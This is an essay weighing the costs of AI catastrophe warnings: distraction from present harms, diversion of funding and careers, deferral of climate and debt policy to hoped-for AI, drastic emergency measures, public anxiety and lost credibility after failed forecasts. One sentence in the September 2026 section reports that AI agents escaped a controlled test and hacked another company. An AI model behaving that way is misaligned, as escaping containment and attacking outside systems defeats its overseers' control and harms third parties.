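Many critics complain that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does. In September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development because of the danger to humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

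The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, makes the same complaint about public policy in general. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve every problem seems to deserve priority over each of them. The institute argues that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use, and lets technical experts displace the nurses and parents who know how hospitals and schools work. Salvaggio likewise thinks AGI distracts researchers from better-defined goals. He cites a survey of AI researchers in which 77% preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly.

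*AGI Hype*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that if lawmakers concentrate on AGI and it never arrives, companies benefit because they can sell ordinary AI with few restrictions. One reader replied that ordinary AI often does harm through the same mechanisms that would make AGI dangerous, so rules aimed at present harms might also help with AGI.

The complaint is right only if talk of catastrophe causes the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the argument. Critics say that such talk increases hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the fear. More investment also needn't reduce concern about present harms, which companies take seriously when their brands are at stake. Lennard's examples also weaken her case somewhat, because the public turned against data centres after years of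 warnings about extinction, including a statement that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in 2023.

### Worry and attention

If the critics are right, people who read about AI catastrophes should worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI threatening humanity. Others read headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

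Participants then rated what harm AI could do, how likely it was and how large its impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe changed their average ratings as follows:

| Rating | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5)** | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| **AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5)** | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| **Impact of present harms (1–10)** | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |
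| **Likelihood of present harms (1–10)** | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third and largest study. The increases in the top row remained significant, though a ten-point version of the same question gave a weaker result. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, regardless of what they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as evidence that one worry about AI rarely replaces another.

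The participants saw only five headlines, far less than years of news coverage, and had no budget to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that it doesn't show what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

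Psychologists have studied the same question with other threats. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so worry about a new danger reduces worry about an old one. The pandemic was a severe test of this. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, people took climate change as seriously as before, and on the fourth their rating fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets that mentioned climate fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that in the United States, Italy and China, as the pandemic took up more attention, people paid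 less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less.

Other evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. Losing attention can matter too. CU Boulder (2020) reported a study in which people who turned their attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, found it more frightening and more worth reducing.

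Institutions may have less attention to spare than individuals. A parliamentary committee that holds ten hearings a year and gives four to AGI has six left for all other problems, however much its members worry about them. Researchers could learn more about this displacement by counting hearings, staff and grants before and after ChatGPT's launch than by running another survey of public worry.

### Where the money and people went

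Money is easier to track than attention, particularly in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Its donors fund work on global poverty, disease and farm animals as well as AI risk, and its main organisations publish their funding figures.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, increased its grants for technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its total giving grew by more than half, to over $1 billion. That is an increase of more than $333 million, compared with $111 million for technical AI safety, so funding for other causes could grow too. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants that year to help people and farm animals.

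Coefficient Giving also supports GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, but by July it had raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 and expects to grant more than twice as much in 2026.

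Money has not simply moved from global health to AI, though global health might have received more if nobody had worried about AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions", but he expects the AI boom to bring in many new donors. In October Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it would donate any shares it gets from its impact investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. A charity that comes to rely on AI fortunes would lose funding if AI shares crashed.

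Cuts in government aid have taken far more from global health than AI safety grants could have. Devex's *Gates doubles down on goals in a world weighed down by crisis* notes that 2025 was the first year this century that preventable child mortality rose. Private funders of global health also spend far more than those of AI safety. The Gates Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* lists $8.47 billion of charitable support, 54 times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety that year.

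The evidence that people are displaced from other problems is clearer. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI because AGI might arrive by 2030. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says the organisation will do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and accepts that those areas "will be more neglected". 80,000 Hours kept its old articles online and continued to list other jobs, but with a higher bar for including them. It also suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. In early 2026 it changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

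80,000 Hours gave the nearness of AGI as a reason for its shift toward AI, which is unusually direct evidence that a belief about timing changed a decision. But some of the shift might have happened anyway, because the organization had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk. The harm also depends on how many of its readers would otherwise have gone into fields such as nuclear security, and on whether other careers services reach them.

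Some effective altruists want the movement to return to its older causes, while others expect AI safety to replace the movement. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes taking on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems. This would widen the agenda beyond traditional AI safety, but problems unrelated to AI might still get little attention.

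### What the money could have done instead

The extra $111 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety could have paid for a lot of malaria prevention. GiveWell has directed more than $1 billion to malaria programmes and estimates that this will save more than 235,000 lives, at about $4,260 each. At that price, the extra money would save

111,000,000 / 4,260 ≈ 26,000 lives.

*Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* gives GiveWell's 2025 range for its top charities as $3,500 to $5,500 per life. At that rate, an extra $111 million would save between 20,000 and 32,000 lives. GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. The extra money might also do less good per dollar than the money already spent. GiveWell compares programmes with a benchmark based on giving cash to very poor people. In 2026, as it expected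 more funding, it lowered its minimum from eight times the benchmark's good per dollar to six times.

The estimated loss of 26,000 lives assumes that all the money would otherwise have gone to malaria programmes. Coefficient Giving might have spent it on biosecurity, farm animal welfare or housing policy, or saved it for later. If a tenth would have gone to malaria programmes, the loss is about 2,600 lives. If donors gave the money only because they were worried about AI, there is no loss.

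AI safety grants may also save lives. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would take about 8.2 billion lives, so lowering its probability by 1 in 315,000 would save 26,000 lives on average. Supporters think $111 million in grants can easily do that. But nobody can measure such a small change, and some grants may raise the risk. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* pointed out that some donations had gone to a charity that became a commercial AI developer.

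Another commenter argued that a 10% chance of AGI was enough to justify spending a few hundred million dollars a year on a danger that almost nobody else was working on. A critic replied that the case also depends on how likely AGI is to arrive later if it doesn't arrive this decade, how likely other catastrophes are each year, and how much lasting damage they would do. Someone who puts the yearly risk of those catastrophes at 1–2% might reasonably prefer to spend some of the money on nuclear disarmament.

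In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price answers a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to spend some money on AI risk, but it also applies to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so we still need another way to decide how to divide the money. AI safety looks underfunded compared with AI itself. The $157 million in grants equals about 0.02% of what the United States now spends on data centres each year.

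### Research budgets that spare AI

Governments can favour AI over other research by sparing it when they cut science funding. In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. The foundation's AI spending would have stayed at about $655 million. Congress rejected most of the cut and approved $8.75 billion in January 2026.

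Protecting AI research explains little of the proposed cut. Moving all of the foundation's AI research money to other fields would have restored only about an eighth of what those fields stood to lose. The administration also objected to much climate and social science research for political reasons, so it would probably have sought large cuts whatever it expected from AI.

AI Now suggests that belief in AGI could also lead to cuts in another way, because governments that expect AGI to make great discoveries soon may think they no longer need to fund science at all. That would be deferral, but AI Now doesn't name an official who cut a budget for that reason. It does describe an earlier public investment in AI, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost American taxpayers a billion dollars in the 1980s. The Reagan administration funded it in the hope of gaining new military abilities and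 out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. AI Now considers the programme a failure even by its own standards.

### Leaving climate change to AI

*Position* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) urges researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. One reason it gives is "generality debt", the backlog of decisions that people postpone because they expect a general-purpose AI to handle them. Salvaggio, a co-author, gives the example of people who use ever more energy in the hope that AGI will tell them how to stop climate change. Investors encourage such hopes. When SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, helped launch the Stargate data centre project in January 2025, he promised that AI would solve problems people had never thought they could solve, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*.

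In October 2024 Eric Schmidt told an energy conference in Washington that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it wasn't organised to meet them. He said he would rather "bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". If the goals were already out of reach, belief in AI can't be the reason for missing them. It can still do harm if it leads people to give up on cutting emissions, because the damage grows the further the world falls short.

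Google reported that its emissions in 2023 were 48% higher than in 2019, although it aimed to halve them by 2030. Microsoft, which had promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, reported a 29% rise between 2020 and 2023. Both companies attributed much of the increase to data centres. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in 2024 that the good AI could do would outweigh its harm to the environment.

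Data centres can use more electricity without emitting more. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024, but the company reported that emissions from their energy use fell 12% because it had bought more clean power. Also, only part of data centres' emissions can be attributed to hopes for AGI.

Delay has a lasting cost because warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people emit. Every 1,000 billion tonnes adds roughly 0.45°C, and the world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year. Suppose countries can cut this to zero in a straight line over 30 years. If AI arrives in ten years, it doubles the speed of any cuts from then on. The table gives the further warming:

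| | AI arrives in ten years | AI doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries start cutting now** | 0.21°C | 0.27°C |
| **Countries wait ten years** | 0.32°C | 0.45°C |

Countries that wait emit 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before they begin. In this example, waiting causes more warming, even if AI arrives, than starting now without it. To make up for the delay, AI would have to help these countries reach zero emissions within ten years of its arrival, or remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply. Waiting might save money if AI made the cuts much cheaper, but a late success would not bring back people who had died in heatwaves or species that had gone extinct.

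AI Now adds that climate policy needs political will, international cooperation and money to rebuild people's homes. Even if an AI designs a better solar panel, a town can still refuse a new power line.

### Growing out of the public debt

A government that expects AI to make the country rich may put off unpopular tax rises and spending cuts. Musk has said that only AI and robots can save the United States from its debts. In March 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that federal debt would rise from 100% of GDP to 156% by 2055.

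The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. That is less than 2% of the roughly $22 trillion that the Congressional Budget Office had expected the government to borrow over those years. The estimate may be too low, because the group assumed that AI would add at most 0.2 percentage points to yearly productivity growth.

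Faster growth reduces debt relative to GDP, but it may also raise interest rates. The yearly change in debt as a percentage of GDP is roughly

*d* + (*r* − *g*) × *b*,

where *b* is the debt and *d* is the deficit before interest, both as percentages of GDP. The interest rate *r* and the growth rate *g* are both after inflation. If *b* is 100, *d* is 2, and *r* and *g* are both 2%, debt rises by 2 points a year. If AI raises growth to 3%, it rises by only 1 point. But Chow and colleagues' estimate implies that *r* would also rise, to about 2.5%, and debt would then rise by 1.5 points a year. Explosive growth would make a bigger difference. At 10% growth and a 6% interest rate, debt would fall by 2 points a year.

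Growth also raises tax revenue, which lowers *d* if spending grows more slowly than revenue. The revenue gain would be smaller if AI shifted income from wages to profits, which the United States generally taxes more lightly.

If the government waits ten years for AI before closing its deficit of 2% of GDP, and growth and interest rates stay the same, its debt reaches 120% of GDP. At an interest rate of 2%, the extra debt of 20% of GDP costs 0.4% of GDP a year, or roughly $130 billion for the United States today. If AI has disappointed investors, the government may have to raise taxes during a slump. Even if AI succeeds, a government with high debt has less room to borrow to support workers who lose their jobs to AI.

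Belief in AI probably explains little of this borrowing so far. American governments of both parties ran large deficits long before ChatGPT, and politicians have often preferred optimistic growth forecasts to tax rises. A government that dropped planned savings from its budget because it expected growth from AI would be better evidence of deferral.

### Waiting for medical breakthroughs

AI speeds up some research, so it can be reasonable to expect better tools later. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, whereas working out one in a laboratory could take months or years. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from the funder Coefficient Giving, considers the possibility that AI will compress decades of biological progress into a few years. But AI may speed up the design of molecules much more than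 laboratory work, clinical trials, regulatory review or manufacturing. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, approve and start producing. If AI makes discovery four times faster, the total falls only from twelve years to nine.

Countries also have to prepare to test and regulate new drugs before those drugs exist. Technion's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026) lists building systems for clinical trials and drug regulation in poorer countries, before AI-enabled treatments outpace them, as a kind of project that Coefficient Giving might fund. A government that neglected this work because it was waiting for AI would delay its patients' access to the treatments.

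Good treatments already exist for many causes of death. According to GiveWell, more than four million young children die each year in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and about seven in eight of them would survive if death rates were as low as in rich countries. No charity could close that gap at once, but vaccines, bed nets and clean water can save some of these children now. GiveWell doesn't appear to be waiting for AI. It aims to make at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants between 2027 and 2032, and expects to spend more than $1 billion on other programmes in 2027.

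## Emergency measures, public alarm and lost credibility

A government may do too little about problems it expects AI to solve. If it expects AI to cause a catastrophe, it may take measures it would normally reject, such as banning a line of research or deciding which software private firms can publish. Talk of catastrophe also frightens people who have no say in policy, and they may ignore the next warning if nothing happens by the expected date.

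### How fear makes drastic measures look cheap

Suppose a disaster would cost a country 1,000 and has a 5% chance of happening. A drastic measure that costs 10 and lowers the chance to 3% saves 20 on average, so it is better than doing nothing. A milder measure that costs 2 and lowers the chance to 3.5% saves 15 on average. The drastic measure saves only 5 more and costs 8 more, so the milder one is better.

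If the disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, lowering its probability by an extra half a percentage point prevents 50 units on average, so the calculation strongly favors the drastic measure. Someone who expects the end of humanity can justify almost any measure this way, as long as it works slightly better than the alternative. But the half point is usually a guess, and the measure may create new dangers.

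Emergency measures also tend to outlast emergencies. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow during a crisis and never shrink fully to their earlier size. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four declared national emergencies were still in force, the oldest dating from the banking crisis of 1933. When a danger doesn't appear, officials can always say that their measures prevented it, which is sometimes true.

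### The famine forecasts and India's sterilisation campaign

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock argued that the United States should stop sending food to countries it couldn't save, including India. The biologist Paul Ehrlich began *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He thought the United States should have pressed India to sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this "coercion in a good cause".

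The fear had some basis. India's population grew from 439 million in 1961 to 548 million in 1971. The monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the country depended on American grain. President Johnson released the shipments a little at a time, partly to make India reform its farming and do more about family planning.

India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and by the late 1960s it was setting sterilisation targets and paying people to have the operation. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. Officials who missed their quotas could lose pay. Some states denied housing, loans or other benefits to people with several children who refused the operation, and in some places the police rounded up men to be sterilised.

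| Year (April to March) | Sterilisations in India |
|---|---|
| **1974–75** | 1.4 million |
| **1975–76** | 2.7 million |
| **1976–77** | 8.3 million |
| **1977–78** | 0.9 million |

In 1976–77, India carried out nearly twice its national target of 4.3 million sterilizations. The Shah Commission, which later investigated the Emergency, recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations.

By then the forecast was already failing. New wheat varieties, fertiliser and irrigation had helped India's wheat harvest more than double between 1965 and 1972, and the worst of the coercion came four years later. Famines killed a few million people worldwide in the 1970s, far fewer than Ehrlich had predicted, and war and bad government caused many of those deaths.

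The forecasts were only one cause of the campaign. Many Indian officials blamed population growth for poverty, whether or not they expected a famine. Gandhi declared the emergency mainly to stay in power after a court found her guilty of breaking election law. India's health minister had proposed compulsory sterilisation in 1967, when fear of famine was at its height, but the government didn't adopt it. Fear of famine led to mass coercion only once courts, newspapers and voters could no longer stop it. The forecasts did give the campaign a justification and bring it foreign support. The World Bank lent money for India's population programme, and its president, Robert McNamara, praised the government's determination when he visited in 1976.

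Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, and sterilisations fell by almost 90% the next year. The campaign also discredited vasectomy, which is simpler and safer than female sterilisation. Men had about three-quarters of the operations in 1976–77. In a national survey in 2019–21, 38% of married women had been sterilised, while 0.3% relied on their husband's vasectomy.

China's one-child policy, which also drew on forecasts of overpopulation, lasted much longer. When it began in 1980, Chinese women were already having about half as many children as they had ten years earlier. In the early 1990s, births fell below the level needed to keep the population stable, but the government kept the policy until the end of 2015.

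### Bans, licences and a single laboratory

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe want a ban. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, as Lindsay (2025) notes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence and halting the construction of data centres. Others want to centralise development. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one international laboratory, with a ban on advanced AI development everywhere else. A worldwide ban also needs some way to deal with countries that refuse, and the last resort would be the kind of attack that the MAIM proposal describes.

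Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against such measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider a measure more extraordinary, and in need of a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

- it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but haven't seen
- it burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, such as a company whose software a criminal might misuse
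- it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order

They doubt that restrictions could keep dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands for long. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, they say, because its basic methods are well known and downloadable models are only months behind the best. To keep control, a government would have to license each new model, then restrict downloadable ones, and perhaps limit what researchers can publish or where they can work, and it would face the same demands with the next powerful technology.

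They compare this to the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Restricting advanced AI also concentrates power. If only three companies are allowed to offer it, the officials who license them gain influence over everyone who depends on it, and one stolen model or faulty update can affect all of those users. Lindsay adds that the companies hoping to build AGI also call for safety rules that would hamper smaller competitors. He puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at almost zero, but his point about competition doesn't depend on that forecast.

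Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Schools, hospitals and power companies would get help finding and fixing security flaws, and firms that make DNA to order would screen for dangerous sequences. These defences work whether an attack comes from a licensed model, a stolen one or a person without AI. They warn in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, as they expect.

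RAND's case for resilience may appeal to people who care more about competition than safety. RAND lists managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries, because harm from accidents and misuse reduces a country's net gain from AI.

### The reply from supporters of restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Kapoor and Narayanan were answering, accepts much of their view that AI will affect jobs slowly. But he thinks its dangers are different, because new models develop abilities that even their makers didn't expect. He thinks this can justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the idea of AI as a normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that wouldn't show that the idea is wrong.

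Supporters of restriction can also point out that regulators already approve medicines and airliners before anyone sells them, and few people call that an emergency power. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has a weakness too. It needs many agencies and local bodies to cooperate for years, and the US government is bad at that.

Delaying attackers by a few months can help a lot if defenders use the time. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the systems of 1,000 hospitals, and attackers will have an equally good model in six months. If the hospitals can use the restricted model and repair 150 systems a month, 900 will be safe in time. If they are also denied access and repair only 20 a month, 120 will be safe. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run for this reason.

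Much of the disagreement comes from people having different dangers in mind. The case for resilience is stronger when the danger is criminals misusing AI, because there are many criminals and models spread quickly. It is weaker when the danger is a system that escapes its developer's control, because better hospital software may not stop an AI much more capable than the people defending against it, and nobody can recover from extinction. Rules for the few companies that can build the most advanced systems would also not affect most other developers.

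### What Congress was considering

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. It would also allow limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

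These proposals are partly extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's standards, because they would let officials act before any harm occurs and would restrict developers for what others might do with a model. But Congress would debate them and courts could review them, and India's campaign had neither check. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which would be too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

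### The alarm of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%. Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X within about a day and a half, according to *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of racing to build a "death machine", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who strongly supports beating China in AI, called the risks frightening and said some safeguards were necessary.

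Some of the alarm was about something AI had already done, rather than forecasts. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked another company. Fear of data centres and job losses had also been building for years.

Polls taken soon afterwards found widespread concern:

| Poll, September 2026 | Finding among US adults |
|---|---|
| **Quinnipiac** | 73% very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
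| **Quinnipiac** | 86% support independent safety standards, even if they slow development |
| **Quinnipiac** | 30% would stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated |
| **Reuters/Ipsos** | 55% think slowing development would be good, 13% bad |
| **Reuters/Ipsos** | 73% put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries |

It is less clear that the alarm changed many minds. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, but the rise was no larger than the poll's three-point margin of error. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI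 over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, despite three years of rapid progress in AI.

Most people didn't want to stop AI development, even temporarily. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow it rather than stop it. Opinion had begun to divide by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. This division could make it harder to pass a law that lasts beyond the next election.

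### Distress and violence

People can tell a pollster they are concerned about AI without being very anxious about it. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports a January 2025 survey of 3,270 German adults that measured anxiety about AI more directly, on a scale from 21 to 147. The average score was 69.6, below the midpoint of 84, but scores varied widely, so some people were much more anxious than average. The survey is nearly two years old, and the scale covers everyday worries about AI as well as fear of catastrophe.

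Therapists say more clients now bring up AI. In *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist, said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. She said clients outside the technology industry were worried too. But Silicon Valley is hardly typical, and nobody has counted how many people need treatment because of such fears. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, explains how imagined scenarios, news coverage and experts' warnings can create a lasting fear of AI in someone who has had no bad experience of it. People who find uncertainty hard to bear are more vulnerable.

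Experts who believe the danger is real can't entirely avoid alarming the public, because keeping quiet would leave people unable to prepare or vote for safeguards. Gardels (2026) argues in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* that admissions of danger frighten people more than they reassure them. If a warning gives people something to do, the distress it causes may at least serve a purpose.

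In rare cases, people who expected a catastrophe have turned to violence or threats. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over an attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that court documents cite his writing about "our impending extinction". In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing and details of the man's mental health emerged, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He had not been convicted by then. Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a reported threat. Wired said the company linked the threat to a former member of the protest group Stop AI, which said it was committed to nonviolence.

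Belief in a coming catastrophe is not enough to make someone violent. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% of American adults, or about 100 million people, were very concerned about human survival, but only a handful of attacks or threats are publicly known. Mental illness, isolation or anger at a particular company may matter more than the belief. Still, even one attack can harm people other than its victims by making it easier to dismiss peaceful critics as dangerous.

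### What happens when the date passes

A failed warning makes people doubt the next one. Suppose good forecasters' warnings come true 60% of the time and bad forecasters' warnings 5%, and a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad. The listener gives the first warning about a 33% chance of coming true. If it fails, the listener decides the forecaster is probably bad and gives the next warning a 21% chance. After a second failure, the chance drops to 13%.

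A warning that states a modest probability should damage its author's credibility much less than a confident prediction that fails. If Hubinger is right that the chance of catastrophe within ten years is a little over 10%, catastrophe probably won't happen by 2036, and a fair listener would hardly hold that against him. But many listeners won't remember the probability. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and that year begins in less than a month. If 2027 passes quietly, opponents of regulation will probably say the alarmists were wrong, even though Kokotajlo never gave the date more than a modest chance.

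In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring up the episode when a company calls a new model dangerous. Warnings of extinction have a further disadvantage, because nobody would be left to credit a correct one, so people can only look back on warnings that haven't come true.

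Tornado warnings provide better evidence, because American weather offices issue thousands of them and about three-quarters are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different shares of false alarms between 1986 and 2004, allowing for other differences such as tornado strength. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, presumably because fewer people had taken shelter.

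A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), casts doubt on that explanation. It surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents' estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would take shelter. People may not do what they say they would, so the casualty figures still count as evidence. But the survey suggests that people forgive some false alarms, at least when sheltering takes only half an hour.

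In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and about 45 million people got the vaccine between October and mid-December. No epidemic came. The government stopped the campaign after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine appears to have caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all.

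Preparing for an epidemic was reasonable, since waiting for proof might have left no time to make a vaccine. But Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticised officials for treating production and vaccination as a single decision, when they could have stored the vaccine and begun injections only if the virus spread. The director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. People have often blamed the campaign for later distrust of vaccines, though nobody has separated its effect from those of other controversies.

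### When a successful repair looks like a false alarm

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–600 billion finding and fixing this "Y2K" problem. When January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

Engineers had good evidence that the problem was real, because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Some of the faults they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

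Sceptics also have evidence. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less than the United States and had few serious failures. Many small firms made almost no preparations and also had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted, and that fixing minor systems after they failed would have been cheaper. Defenders reply that these countries relied less on old computers and benefited from repairs that American software companies had already made. Both sides may be right, if repairing systems at banks and power companies prevented serious failures while much of the work on office equipment achieved nothing.

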